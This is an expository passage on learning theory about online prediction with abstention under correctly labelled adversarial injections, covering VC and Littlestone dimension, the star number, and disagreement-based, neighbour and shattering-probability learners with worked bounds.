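# Abstention in online prediction against correctly labelled adversarial examples

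## The prediction game and what the learner is charged for

Online prediction is a branch of machine learning theory in which a learner, meaning any algorithm or fixed rule, labels examples one at a time and finds out after each one whether its label was right. The classical theory assumes either that the examples are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution or that an adversary picks every one to cause errors. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proposes a model between these two. Most of the stream may consist of independent draws, but an adversary can insert as many examples as it likes, and the learner isn't told which are which. The adversary can't change the labels, so even the inserted examples are labelled correctly. The learner may decline to answer, which counts as an error on an ordinary example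 but not on an inserted one.

Goel and colleagues asked whether a learner with this option can do about as well as it would on independent draws alone, or, in their words, "Is there a statistical price for certainty in sequential prediction?" The answer depends a good deal on whether the learner knows the distribution of the ordinary examples.

### The protocol

Before the stream starts, the adversary chooses a clean distribution $D$ over the possible examples and a target $f^*$, the rule that gives every example its true label, 0 or 1. The target belongs to a hypothesis class $\mathcal{F}$, a set of possible labelling rules. The learner knows the class but not which member of it is the target. The stream then runs for $T$ rounds ($T$ is the horizon), and each round $t$ has four steps:

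1. The adversary sets a hidden switch $c_t$ to 1 if it wants to inject an example and to 0 if it does not.
2. If $c_t = 1$, the adversary picks the example $x_t$, with no restriction. If $c_t = 0$, nature draws $x_t$ from $D$, independently of everything that came before.
3. The learner sees $x_t$ and outputs 0, 1 or $\bot$, the symbol for an abstention.
4. The learner sees the true label $y_t = f^*(x_t)$.

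A round with $c_t = 0$ is a clean round, and the examples the adversary picks are injected examples. The adversary can inject any number of them. It may take over half the stream or, as Yu and Blanchard (2026) note in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, all of it.

The order of the first two steps matters. The adversary commits to $c_t$ before it sees the fresh draw. If examples lay between 0 and 1 and the adversary could see each draw before deciding whether to substitute its own example, it could let through only the draws above 0.9 and replace the rest. The remaining clean examples would then no longer be a sample from $D$, and theorems about independent draws from $D$ would not apply to them.

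### Mistakes and wrongful abstentions

The learner runs up two kinds of error:

$$\text{Mistakes} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_t \in \{0,1\} \text{ and } \hat{y}_t \neq y_t\big]$$

$$\text{Wrongful abstentions} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[c_t = 0 \text{ and } \hat{y}_t = \bot\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the learner's output, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The papers call the two sums misclassification error and abstention error. Wrong predictions count on every round, clean or injected, but abstentions count only on clean rounds.

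A short stream shows how the learner is scored. The examples are numbers between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis class contains, for each cut-off $a$, the threshold rule $h_a$ that labels $x$ as 1 if $x \geq a$ and 0 otherwise. The target is $h_{0.5}$. The decisions in the table follow no particular strategy.

| Round | Example | Origin (hidden) | Learner's output | True label | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
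| 1 | 0.30 | clean | abstains | 0 | wrongful abstention |
| 2 | 0.70 | clean | 1 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 0.52 | injected | abstains | 1 | none |
| 4 | 0.51 | injected | 0 | 1 | mistake |
| 5 | 0.10 | injected | 0 | 0 | none |
| 6 | 0.45 | clean | abstains | 0 | wrongful abstention |

The learner ends with one mistake and two wrongful abstentions, but it can work out only the number of mistakes. It finds the error in round 4 by comparing its predictions with the labels. It also knows that it abstained three times, but how many of those abstentions count against it, from none to three, depends on the hidden column. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, stresses that the learner never sees that column, even in hindsight. A learner therefore cannot tune its caution by watching its own score. Heinzler also considers a gentler rule,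 which the actual protocol does not allow, under which the learner would find out after each abstention whether the example had been an injection. It could then abstain until it had gathered $n$ examples that it knew to be clean, making exactly $n$ wrongful abstentions, and use those examples to estimate the distribution.

A learner can avoid all mistakes by always abstaining, but it then makes $T$ wrongful abstentions if every round is clean. It can avoid all wrongful abstentions by never abstaining, but it then has no protection against mistakes on the adversary's examples. The goal is to keep both counts small, preferably a vanishing share of $T$. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, add the two counts and study the expected sum, averaging over the clean draws and any randomness in the learner or the adversary. Others keep the counts separate,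 because a learner can often reduce one by increasing the other.

Such targets are reasonable because the learner is not penalized for abstaining on injected examples. Suppose $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and the adversary injects on half the rounds. A learner that abstained on all 500,000 injections would incur no penalty for doing so. If each abstention carried a fixed penalty, however small, the learner's total penalty would grow in proportion to the number of injections.

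The papers are motivated by applications where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. Goel and colleagues describe a doctor whose patient has symptoms outside the doctor's competence, and a self-driving car that should hand control to the driver when it meets weather or road signs absent from its training. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give the example of speculative execution in computer processors. A processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts work on that branch before it has evaluated the condition. A right guess saves time and a wrong one wastes computation. Abstaining means waiting for the condition to be evaluated, as a conventional processor would. On ordinary workloads, waiting forfeits the speed-up, so it should count against the learner. On adversarial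 inputs, the aim is only to be no slower than a conventional processor, and waiting achieves that. This example fits the prediction game better than the medical one because the processor evaluates the condition anyway, so it learns the true label even when it did not guess.

### What the labels leave open

The version space is the set of hypotheses that agree with every true label the learner has used so far. In round 1 of the table, 0.30 has label 0, so the cut-off lies above 0.30. In round 2, 0.70 has label 1, so the cut-off is at most 0.70. The version space is then the set of thresholds with $0.30 < a \leq 0.70$.

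The disagreement region is the set of examples on which at least two hypotheses in the version space differ. Outside it, all the hypotheses give the same label, so the learner cannot make a mistake by predicting that label. After round 2, the region consists of the points strictly between 0.30 and 0.70. It contains the example injected in round 4 but not the one injected in round 5, at 0.10, so predicting the label of the latter carried no risk.

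Because the labels are always correct, no injected example can remove the target from the version space. The adversary can still choose which wrong hypotheses to eliminate and in what order.

### Shattering, and learning from independent draws

How fast the version space shrinks depends on how rich the hypothesis class is, and learning theory measures richness by shattering. A class shatters a set of points if its members produce every possible labelling of them, which for $k$ points means all $2^k$ patterns of zeros and ones. Thresholds shatter the single point 0.4: the threshold at 0.2 gives it label 1 and the threshold at 0.6 gives it label 0. They do not shatter the pair 0.4 and 0.6, because no threshold gives 1 to the smaller number and 0 to the larger. (An example lies in the disagreement region exactly when the version space shatters it on its own, and several of the algorithms that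 appear later extend this idea to larger sets.)

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$ of a class is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds have $d = 1$. Rules that give label 1 inside one interval and 0 outside it have $d = 2$, because they shatter pairs but cannot produce the pattern 1, 0, 1 on three points. Unions of at most five intervals have $d = 10$, the value used in the numerical illustrations below.

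When every example is an independent draw from one distribution, finite VC dimension is enough for learning. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, in *Predicting {0,1}-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points* (1990), constructed prediction strategies that are optimal to within a constant factor. Their method errs on the next draw with probability at most $d/(n+1)$ after $n$ labelled draws. Summing over a million rounds with $d = 10$ gives

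$$\sum_{n=0}^{T-1} \frac{10}{n+1} \approx 10\,(\ln T + 0.58) \approx 144$$

expected mistakes at most, without a single abstention. Some growth with $\ln T$ is unavoidable. The appendix to *Expected Worst Case Regret via Stochastic Sequential Covering* (2022) proves that thresholds already force expected mistakes of order $\log T$ on any predictor, even when all the draws are independent. A figure of this kind, proportional to $d$ and to the logarithm of the horizon, is the natural benchmark for a learner under attack.

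### Mistake trees, and learning against an adversary

If the adversary picks every example, VC dimension is the wrong measure. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, found the right one by considering how the adversary can force mistakes. The analysis uses a binary tree with an example at each branching point, where one branch stands for label 0 and the other for label 1. The class shatters the tree if every path from the root to the bottom agrees with some hypothesis in the class. Given such a tree, the adversary presents the example at the root, waits for the prediction, declares the opposite label to be the true one and follows that label's branch to the next example. The learner errs at every level, yet some hypothesis in the class fits all the labels. The adversary chooses its target as it goes, but it can predict a deterministic learner's answers,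 so it could equally well have fixed the target in advance.

The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest full tree that the class shatters. Littlestone proved that for a finite class it equals the best mistake bound a deterministic learner can guarantee, and that the standard optimal algorithm attains this bound. The algorithm predicts the label whose surviving hypotheses have the larger Littlestone dimension, so a mistake leaves it with the set of smaller dimension. *Agnostic Online Learning*, by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, also states the result for infinite classes. It adds that randomizing predictions doesn't help the learner much, because some sequence still forces the expected number of mistakes to be at least half the dimension.

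For a finite class, the dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses, and it can be far smaller. Littlestone's example is the class of rules that give label 1 to exactly one point and 0 to all others. With $2^{20}$ points there are $2^{20}$ such rules, so the logarithm is 20. But a learner that predicts 0 until its first mistake errs only when the special point appears, and that mistake identifies the target, so the dimension is 1.

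Thresholds, by contrast, have infinite Littlestone dimension. The tree given in *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) consists of midpoints, with 0.5 at the root. If the label there is 1, the cut-off is at most 0.5 and the next example is 0.25; if the label is 0, the next example is 0.75. Both labels are still possible at either point, so the tree of depth 2 is complete. Every interval of positive length has a midpoint, so the tree can be extended to any depth.

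The VC dimension never exceeds the Littlestone dimension, because a shattered set of $k$ points gives a shattered tree of depth $k$, with the first point at the root, the second at both nodes below it, and so on. The gap can be infinite, since thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1 and infinite Littlestone dimension. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) frames the subject by this contrast. A class is learnable from independent draws if and only if its VC dimension is finite, but a finite mistake bound against a full adversary requires finite Littlestone dimension, which excludes even a class as simple as thresholds.

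The injection model covers both a stream of independent draws, when the adversary never injects, and a fully adversarial stream, when it injects on every round. In the second case, the adversary could force a learner that cannot abstain to make mistakes on thresholds indefinitely. Abstention is meant to restore guarantees on the scale of the VC dimension.

### What the adversary can and cannot steer

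Most of the arguments for such guarantees rest on exchangeability, which means that independent draws from one distribution are equally likely to arrive in any order. If there are no ties, the last of 100 clean draws is therefore the largest with probability 1/100. In general, the $n$th clean draw sets a new record with probability $1/n$, so a million clean draws set $1 + 1/2 + \cdots + 1/1{,}000{,}000$ records on average, or about 14.4. The logarithms in this field come largely from sums like this one. The calculation doesn't depend on knowing the distribution, which makes it especially useful to a learner that doesn't know it.

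Injections do not spoil the argument by themselves. The adversary can choose when the next clean example arrives, but not what it will be. How much more it can do depends on what it knows:

- An oblivious adversary fixes all its injections, both the rounds and the examples, before the stream starts. It may choose them at random, but it cannot react to anything.
- An adaptive adversary chooses them as the stream goes on, after seeing the earlier clean draws and the learner's earlier decisions. If the learner abstains at 0.52, it can try 0.51 next.

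Even the adaptive adversary must set $c_t$ before the draw of round $t$. It is still much harder to handle than an oblivious one because, as Yu and Blanchard observe, it can interfere with whatever the learner is trying to estimate from its history. Some guarantees against oblivious adversaries use only exchangeability. Blanchard and colleagues point out that some of their results therefore still hold if the adversary also picks the clean examples, provided that these then arrive in random order.

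Step 4 of the protocol also varies. Under full feedback the learner sees the label after every round, while under censored feedback it always sees the example but sees the label only after rounds on which it predicted. It can still count its mistakes under censored feedback, but its version space shrinks more slowly. In the table, the six rounds confine the cut-off to between 0.45 and 0.51 under full feedback. If the learner had made the same decisions under censored feedback, it would have no labels from rounds 1, 3 and 6, and would know only that the cut-off lies between 0.10 and 0.51.

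### An attack on training and testing at once

Research on adversarial examples usually separates test-time attacks, in which the learner trains on clean data but is tested on altered inputs, from training-time attacks, or poisoning, in which the adversary tampers with the training data but the test inputs are clean. Goel and colleagues note that the injection model combines the two. Each injected example is first a test input, which the learner must label or abstain on, and then becomes training data, which the learner uses with its label to make later predictions.

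Adversarial examples can distort the learner's estimate of the clean distribution even when they are correctly labelled. Suppose that half of all clean examples fall below 0.5. A learner that has seen 100 clean examples would count about 50 there and estimate the share correctly. If the adversary adds 900 examples at 0.10, all with their true label, the count becomes about 950 out of 1,000. Any rule that abstains on examples from a rare region could now be badly wrong about which regions are rare, and the learner cannot tell afterwards which examples were clean.

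But the sequential setting also limits what poisoning can achieve. Edelman and Goel compare it with earlier work on correctly labelled poisoning of a fixed training set, where the attacker may use any number of examples to spoil the prediction at a single test point. Even straight-line boundaries in the plane turned out not to be robustly learnable in that setting. In the sequential setting, the same tactic spoils the prediction in only one round. If each attack on a clean example took 999 injections, a million rounds would have room for only 1,000 attacks. The learner would do well overall as long as it abstained on the injected examples or labelled them correctly.

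The learner can label injected examples correctly, so it doesn't need to detect them. To detect an injection, it would have to decide from a single example whether that example came from the clean distribution, which Goel and colleagues call nearly impossible. An adversary can always inject an example that looks ordinary. But if the learner already knows that 0.30 has label 0, an injection at 0.10 does no harm as a test example, because the learner can label it without knowing where it came from. On each round, the learner must decide whether a prediction is safe enough to risk. In the threshold problem, the simplest policy is to predict only when every hypothesis in the version space agrees.

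## Thresholds and unions of intervals: abstaining wherever the label is uncertain

On thresholds, a learner that predicts only when every hypothesis in the version space gives the same label never errs, and it wrongly abstains about 28 times in expectation over a million rounds. On unions of intervals, the same policy can lead the learner to abstain on every clean example, and it does much better if it accepts a few mistakes.

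### Forcing mistakes on a learner that always answers

Suppose first that the learner may not abstain. The adversary injects on every round and works down the tree of midpoints from the previous section. It starts at 0.5 and always presents the midpoint of the gap between the largest example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1, so each label halves the gap.

Randomizing its predictions does not help the learner. The adversary can draw the cut-off uniformly from $[0,1]$ before the stream starts, so that 0.5 has label 1 with probability 1/2. Whichever label appears, the cut-off is still uniformly distributed over the remaining half, so the midpoint of that half also has label 1 with probability 1/2, and so on. Any learner that must answer therefore errs with probability 1/2 on every round, which means 500,000 expected mistakes in a million rounds, although the VC dimension is 1. The adversary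 doesn't need to watch the learner, because the cut-off determines all the injections in advance.

The attack needs unlimited precision, since a million halvings take a million binary digits. If examples were 64-bit numbers, a learner could always predict the label that fits more of the remaining cut-offs. Each mistake would then rule out at least half of them, so the learner would make at most about 64 mistakes. But other classes present the same difficulty. As Goel and colleagues point out from earlier work, an adversary can force linearly many mistakes on exactly those classes that contain threshold problems of unbounded size.

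### Abstaining inside the gap

The disagreement-based learner predicts when all hypotheses in the version space give the same label and abstains otherwise. For thresholds, it only needs to store two numbers, the largest example $L$ with label 0 and the smallest example $R$ with label 1. It predicts 0 at or below $L$, predicts 1 at or above $R$, and abstains between them. After every round, including rounds where it abstained, it uses the true label to update $L$ or $R$.

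This learner makes no mistakes, because it never predicts inside the disagreement region. On the six-round stream from the previous section, it would abstain on every round except the fifth, where it would correctly label 0.10 as 0. Three of those abstentions would be wrongful, compared with two wrongful abstentions and one mistake for the decisions in the table. The midpoint adversary would make it abstain a million times, but none of those abstentions would be penalized.

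To count the wrongful ones, consider the moment when the $n$th clean example arrives, and look at all $n$ clean examples together. The learner abstains on the new one only if it lies strictly between $L$ and $R$. It must then be either the largest of the $n$ with label 0 or the smallest of the $n$ with label 1, because any clean example closer to the cut-off on the same side would already have moved $L$ or $R$ past it. At most two of the $n$ examples fit this description. By exchangeability, the newest is one of those two with probability at most $2/n$. The first clean example can cost at most one abstention, so the expected total is at most

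$$1 + \sum_{n=2}^{T} \frac{2}{n} \approx 2 \ln T + 0.15,$$

or about 27.8 for a million rounds.

Goel and colleagues state the result as zero mistakes and at most $2 \log T$ wrongful abstentions. Their proof sketch gives the probability that the $n$th draw causes an abstention as $1/n$, which is too small; Heinzler repeats the argument with the correct factor of 2. The bound is nearly tight when every round is clean and half of the clean examples fall on each side of the cut-off. The $n$th draw then causes an abstention with probability exactly $(2 - 2^{1-n})/n$, and these probabilities add up to about 27.4.

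Injections cannot push the total above this bound. A correctly labelled injection can only raise $L$ or lower $R$, so it may prevent this learner from abstaining on a later clean example but can never cause an abstention.

### Why an adaptive adversary gains nothing

An adaptive adversary chooses when clean examples arrive, which might seem to break the argument. For example, after seeing $n-1$ clean draws, it could allow another only if they left an unusually wide gap. Given that the $n$th clean draw appears, the probability that it falls in the gap may then be well above $2/n$.

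The bound on the expected total still holds because, as Goel and colleagues point out, the argument uses only the values of the clean examples, and the adversary controls only their positions. Suppose a list of $T$ clean examples is drawn before the stream starts, and in each round the adversary either releases the next entry or injects something else. The learner can abstain wrongfully on entry $n$ only if that entry lies in the gap left by entries 1 to $n-1$, which depends only on the list and the target. So the number of wrongful abstentions never exceeds the number of such entries in the whole list, released or not, and the expected number of such entries is at most 27.8.

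This requires the adversary to commit before it sees the draw. Otherwise, it could release only draws just above $L$, and each clean example would barely narrow the gap.

### The same rule in two older fields

The disagreement-based learner comes from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may abstain. The strictest form, perfect selective classification, requires every prediction to be correct and aims to predict as often as possible. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls the learner's rule the "consistent selective strategy" and proves that any classifier guaranteed to make no errors must abstain wherever this rule does. This is because when the rule abstains on $x$, two hypotheses that fit all the labels so far disagree about $x$. Any prediction on $x$ contradicts one of them, and that one could be the target.

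A learner that must never make a mistake therefore cannot improve on the disagreement-based learner for any hypothesis class. The proof does not rule out a learner that abstains less by allowing a small probability of error or a limited number of mistakes.

The rule also appears in active learning, where examples arrive without labels and the learner tries to request as few labels as possible. Hanneke (2015), in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms*, states the principle behind the CAL algorithm, named after its inventors Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, as "never request a label that can be deduced from information already obtained". CAL requests labels exactly where the disagreement-based learner abstains, so any bound on the number of abstentions also bounds the number of label requests, and vice versa. For thresholds, it would request about 28 labels in a million independent draws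 and deduce the rest.

In the prediction game the learner doesn't have to request labels, but here too it learns something new only on rounds where it abstains. The rule is therefore useless under censored feedback, which hides the label after an abstention. The learner would see only labels it already knew, so its version space would never shrink and it would keep abstaining on nearly every clean example.

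### The star number

The exchangeability argument extends beyond thresholds. Edelman and Goel call a clean example attackable if some set of correctly labelled injections could make a learner that has seen the other clean examples abstain on it. If at most $m$ of any $n$ clean examples are attackable, the learner abstains on the $n$th with probability at most $m/n$. It remains to bound $m$ for the class in question.

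Since injections only shrink the disagreement region, an example is attackable for the disagreement-based learner exactly when it lies in the region that the other $n-1$ clean examples leave. Some hypothesis must then agree with the target on all the others and differ from it on this one. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, defined a measure of how many examples can be in this position at once. The star number $\mathfrak{s}$ of a class is the largest number of examples $x_1, \ldots, x_{\mathfrak{s}}$ for which the class contains a central hypothesis $h_0$ and further hypotheses $h_1, \ldots, h_{\mathfrak{s}}$ such that, among these examples, $h_i$ differs from $h_0$ only on $x_i$. With the target as the centre, the attackable clean examples form such a star, so there are at most $\mathfrak{s}$ of them. The expected number of wrongful abstentions is therefore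 at most

$$\sum_{n=1}^{T} \min\left(1, \frac{\mathfrak{s}}{n}\right) \leq \mathfrak{s}\left(1 + \ln \frac{T}{\mathfrak{s}}\right)$$

whenever $T \geq \mathfrak{s}$.

The star number of thresholds is 2. Two examples on opposite sides of the cut-off form a star, because shifting the cut-off can flip the label of either one alone. Three examples cannot form a star, because at least two lie on the same side, and any threshold that flips the label of the farther one also flips the label of the nearer one.

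*A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) analyzes the same rule using the smallest subset of the labelled examples that leaves the same version space as all of them. For thresholds this subset consists of $L$ and $R$, however long the stream has been. Hanneke reports that the subset's largest possible size, over all data sets, is exactly the star number $\mathfrak{s}$. Hanneke also shows that after $m$ clean draws, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a fresh draw lands in the disagreement region with probability at most a constant times $(\mathfrak{s} + \log(1/\delta))/m$.

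The star number is at least the VC dimension, because any set that the class shatters is also a star. One hypothesis labels every point 0, and for each point another hypothesis labels only that point 1. But intervals have VC dimension 2 and an infinite star number, because for any finite set of points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, some interval $h_0$ contains none of them, and the interval $h_i = [x_i, x_i]$ contains only $x_i$.

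A learner that abstains wherever the label is uncertain can end up abstaining on every clean example. Suppose that clean examples are uniform on $[0,1]$ and that the target gives label 1 only to the point 0.5. Every clean draw then has label 0, but before seeing each label the learner cannot rule out that this draw is the one point with label 1, so it abstains every time.

This is a worst case over clean distributions. If the class allows only one interval and the target interval contains one clean example in a thousand, the learner needs about 1,000 clean draws to get its first example with label 1. After that, the label is uncertain only near the two ends of the interval. But if the class allows two intervals, finding the first gives no information about where the second might be. Goel and colleagues use this case, with a second interval that clean examples rarely hit, to show that the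 rule is too cautious, because the learner keeps abstaining on clean examples that almost all have label 0.

Requiring a minimum width makes the star number of intervals finite, but it grows as that width shrinks. Hanneke and Yang show that intervals of width at least $w$ within $[0,1]$ have a star number between $\lfloor 2/w \rfloor$ and $\lfloor 2/w \rfloor + 2$. For $w = 0.01$ that is about 200, and the bound above allows some 1,900 wrongful abstentions in a million rounds. Most familiar classes have no such restriction. Axis-aligned rectangles have an infinite star number, as do linear separators in two or more dimensions. Goel and colleagues cite a characterization showing that a learner that never errs can guarantee a vanishing abstention rate on independent draws, whatever their distribution, only if the star number is finite.

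### Predicting between neighbours that agree

Goel and colleagues propose a bolder learner for unions of intervals. Let the class contain all unions of at most $k$ intervals, so that $d = 2k$. The learner finds the nearest example it has seen on each side of the new one. If both have the same label, it predicts that label. If they differ, or if one side has no example at all, it abstains. (If it has seen the new example before, it repeats the known label.)

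In this example of the rule, $k = 2$ and the target gives label 1 on $[0.20, 0.30]$ and $[0.60, 0.65]$. The learner has already seen 0.10, 0.40 and 0.90 with label 0, and 0.25 with label 1.

| Example | Origin (hidden) | Nearest neighbours and labels | Learner's output | True label | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | clean | 0.40 (0) and 0.90 (0) | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.62 | injected | 0.40 (0) and 0.70 (0) | 0 | 1 | mistake |
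| 0.58 | clean | 0.40 (0) and 0.62 (1) | abstains | 0 | wrongful abstention |
| 0.95 | clean | 0.90 (0) and none | abstains | 0 | wrongful abstention |

The disagreement-based learner would have abstained at 0.70, because the second interval could have contained that point. The bolder learner avoids that abstention but then makes a mistake at 0.62.

The bound on mistakes comes from counting how often the label changes when the examples seen so far are listed from left to right. Before the four rounds above, the labels were 0, 1, 0, 0, with two changes. Each mistake puts a 1 between two 0s or a 0 between two 1s, which adds two changes, and no other example lowers the count. The target has at most $k$ intervals and so at most $2k$ boundaries, which means the labels change at most $2k$ times. The learner therefore makes at most $k = d/2$ mistakes. In the table, the mistake at 0.62 brings the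 count to four, the maximum for two intervals, so the learner will make no more mistakes.

An adversary can force all $k$ mistakes by first revealing a point with label 0 on either side of every interval and then injecting one point inside each. The proposition in the 2023 paper bounds the mistakes by the number of intervals, but its proof gives twice that number. Counting the label changes confirms the smaller bound.

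For wrongful abstentions, we count how many of $n$ clean examples are attackable. If $x$ has a clean neighbour on each side and no boundary of the target lies between those two neighbours, every example the adversary could inject between them has the same label as $x$. The nearest examples on both sides of $x$ then agree, and the learner predicts. An attackable example must therefore be the smallest or largest of the $n$, or have a boundary between it and a neighbouring clean example. Each of the $2k$ boundaries can make at most two clean examples attackable, one on either side, so including the two extremes, at most $4k + 2$ are attackable.

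The $n$th clean draw thus triggers an abstention with probability at most $(4k+2)/n$. Whether it is attackable depends only on the clean draws and the target, so the argument about the prewritten list covers adaptive adversaries here as well. For $k = 5$ and $T = 1{,}000{,}000$,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{T} \min\left(1, \frac{22}{n}\right) \approx 257.$$

The original bound on wrongful abstentions is $2k \log T$, or about 138 in this case, and comes from treating $k$ intervals as $k$ thresholds. But each interval has two ends, and the learner also abstains on clean examples that lie beyond all those it has seen. On a clean stream where every interval and every stretch between or beyond the intervals has a fixed positive share of the examples, the expected number of wrongful abstentions grows like $(4k+2)\ln T$, so the original bound has the right dependence on $T$ but too small a constant.

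| Class | Learner | Mistakes | Expected wrongful abstentions, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | disagreement-based | 0 | at most about 28 |
| Unions of five intervals | disagreement-based | 0 | up to 1,000,000 |
| Unions of five intervals | neighbour rule | at most 5 | at most about 257 |

Injections can now do harm, unlike on thresholds. If the adversary had not injected 0.62, the learner would have found 0.40 and 0.70 on either side of 0.58 and predicted correctly instead of abstaining. The adversary had to reveal the second interval to cause that abstention.

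### Which mistakes are worth risking

The neighbour rule predicts where it can make only a limited number of mistakes, even if it is not confident of the label. Once it has seen label 0 at the points 0 and 1, it predicts 0 everywhere between them, although it knows almost nothing about the labels there. A mistake would reveal an interval or a gap that the learner did not know about, and the target has a limited number of these. Between neighbouring points with different labels, a wrong prediction would only shift the estimated position of a boundary that the learner already knew existed. The midpoint adversary could cause such mistakes indefinitely, so the learner abstains there.

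The number of label changes still to be found, at most $2k$, is a simple potential. It measures the remaining uncertainty, never rises, and falls by two at each mistake. Edelman and Goel find the same design in the 2023 learners for VC dimension one and for rectangles, which look quite different at first. Those learners also predict only when an error would be certain to shrink the version space meaningfully. Blanchard and colleagues likewise use the two-step argument for wrongful abstentions when the clean distribution is unknown and the adversary is oblivious. They show that the learner would abstain at only a few positions in any history, then apply exchangeability to the clean positions.

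Neither learner in this section uses the clean distribution, but the neighbour rule relies on the order of points on a line. Examples in a general class have no left and right neighbours, so a learner that risks mistakes needs another way to judge how much it would learn from each one. If it knows the clean distribution, it can use the probability that its version space shatters a few fresh draws from that distribution.

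## Any class of finite VC dimension when the clean distribution is known

A learner that knows the clean distribution $D$ can handle every class of finite VC dimension, even against an adaptive adversary. For VC dimension $d = 10$ and a million rounds, the best guarantee so far is about 480 mistakes and at most 2 expected wrongful abstentions. The learner still doesn't know the target or which rounds are clean. It uses $D$ to work out how much it would learn from a wrong prediction. The neighbour rule could judge this only because its examples lay on a line.

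### Why a finite cover fails

The obvious plan is to replace the class $\mathcal{F}$ with a finite cover, a set of hypotheses such that every member of $\mathcal{F}$ agrees with some member of the set on nearly all clean draws. Goel and colleagues note that a class of VC dimension $d$ has covers of size $T^{O(d)}$ for which the probability of disagreement on a clean draw is a negative power of $T$. The Littlestone dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size, so the cover has Littlestone dimension $O(d \log T)$. An optimal online learner run on the cover would therefore seem to make $O(d \log T)$ mistakes against any adversary, without ever abstaining.

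The plan fails because the target need not belong to the cover. Some member of the cover agrees with the target on almost every clean draw, but it may disagree with the target on every injected example. Suppose that $D$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and that the cover consists of the thresholds at 0, 0.000001, 0.000002 and so on up to 1. Let the true cut-off be 0.5000005. The adversary injects 0.5000003, with label 0, and 0.5000007, with label 1. Every threshold in the cover gives these two points the same label, so the two injections empty the version space and the mistake bound no longer applies. The adversary can go on halving the space between the two points, where the cover does not help the learner. The same attack works on a finer grid at a smaller scale.

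So the learner has to keep the whole class, whose version space always contains the target, and find another use for $D$.

### Shattering probabilities

For a version space $V$, the $k$-shattering probability is the chance that $V$ shatters $k$ fresh clean draws:

$$\rho_k(V) = \Pr_{X_1,\dots,X_k \sim D}\big[V \text{ shatters } X_1,\dots,X_k\big].$$

A list with a repeated point counts as not shattered, and $\rho_0(V) = 1$ when $V$ is nonempty. The probability $\rho_1(V)$ is the chance that a clean draw lands in the disagreement region. Each $\rho_k(V)$ with $k$ above the VC dimension is zero. Removing hypotheses from $V$ cannot increase any of these probabilities.

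The higher probabilities can reflect a lot of progress that $\rho_1$ doesn't, as the class of single intervals shows. Let $D$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, and suppose the learner has seen 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.99, all with label 0. The target interval must then fit inside one of 100 gaps of width 0.01. Any unseen point could still have label 1, so $\rho_1(V) = 1$, and the disagreement-based learner would abstain on every new clean example. But the version space can shatter two points only if they fall in the same gap, so $\rho_2(V) = 100 \times 0.01^2 = 0.01$.

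When a new example $x$ arrives, let $V^{x \to 0}$ and $V^{x \to 1}$ be the sets of hypotheses in $V$ that give it label 0 and label 1. If the label is 0, $\rho_2$ hardly changes. If the label is 1, the interval contains $x$, and two fresh draws are shattered only when they fall in the same gap as $x$ and on opposite sides of it. This happens with probability at most 0.00005, so label 1 would reduce $\rho_2$ at least 200-fold. The learner can safely predict 0, because if it is wrong it learns almost everything about where the interval is.

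Hanneke had used the shattering of larger sets in earlier work on active learning, but with guarantees that were asymptotic and depended on the distribution. Heinzler points out that the idea has a further advantage in the injection model. The learner compares each new example with imaginary fresh draws from $D$, not with the examples in its history, so the adversary cannot distort the comparison by adding examples to that history.

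### The level-by-level learner

The 2023 learner works with one shattering probability at a time. The size $k$ of the sets it is considering is its current level.

1. Start at level $k = d$ with $V = \mathcal{F}$.
2. When $x$ arrives, compute $\rho_k(V^{x \to 0})$ and $\rho_k(V^{x \to 1})$.
3. If both are at least $0.6\,\rho_k(V)$, abstain. Otherwise, predict the label with the larger value.
4. Update $V$ with the true label. If $\rho_k(V) \leq T^{-k}$, move down to the next level whose probability is still above its own threshold.
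5. At level 0, predict only when all hypotheses in $V$ agree.

(The original learner moves down only one level per round. Skipping the levels that are already below their thresholds avoids a few exceptional rounds in the proof.)

A mistake at level $k$ means the true label had the smaller value, which was below $0.6\,\rho_k(V)$. So each mistake cuts the current shattering probability by more than 40%. The learner abstains when neither label would cut it by that much.

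To bound the wrongful abstentions, Goel and colleagues show that clean examples rarely lead to this situation. Fix an example $x$ and a list $A$ of $k$ fresh draws. Then

$$\mathbf{1}[V^{x\to 0} \text{ shatters } A] + \mathbf{1}[V^{x\to 1} \text{ shatters } A] \leq \mathbf{1}[V \text{ shatters } A] + \mathbf{1}[V \text{ shatters } A \text{ and } x \text{ together}].$$

If one of the two subclasses shatters $A$, so does $V$, which contains it. If both do, the learner can combine either label of $x$ with any pattern on $A$, so $V$ shatters the larger set too. This is a form of inclusion-exclusion. Averaging over $A$ gives

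$$\rho_k(V^{x\to 0}) + \rho_k(V^{x\to 1}) \leq \rho_k(V) + \sigma_k(V,x),$$

where $\sigma_k(V,x)$ is the probability that $V$ shatters $x$ together with $k$ fresh draws.

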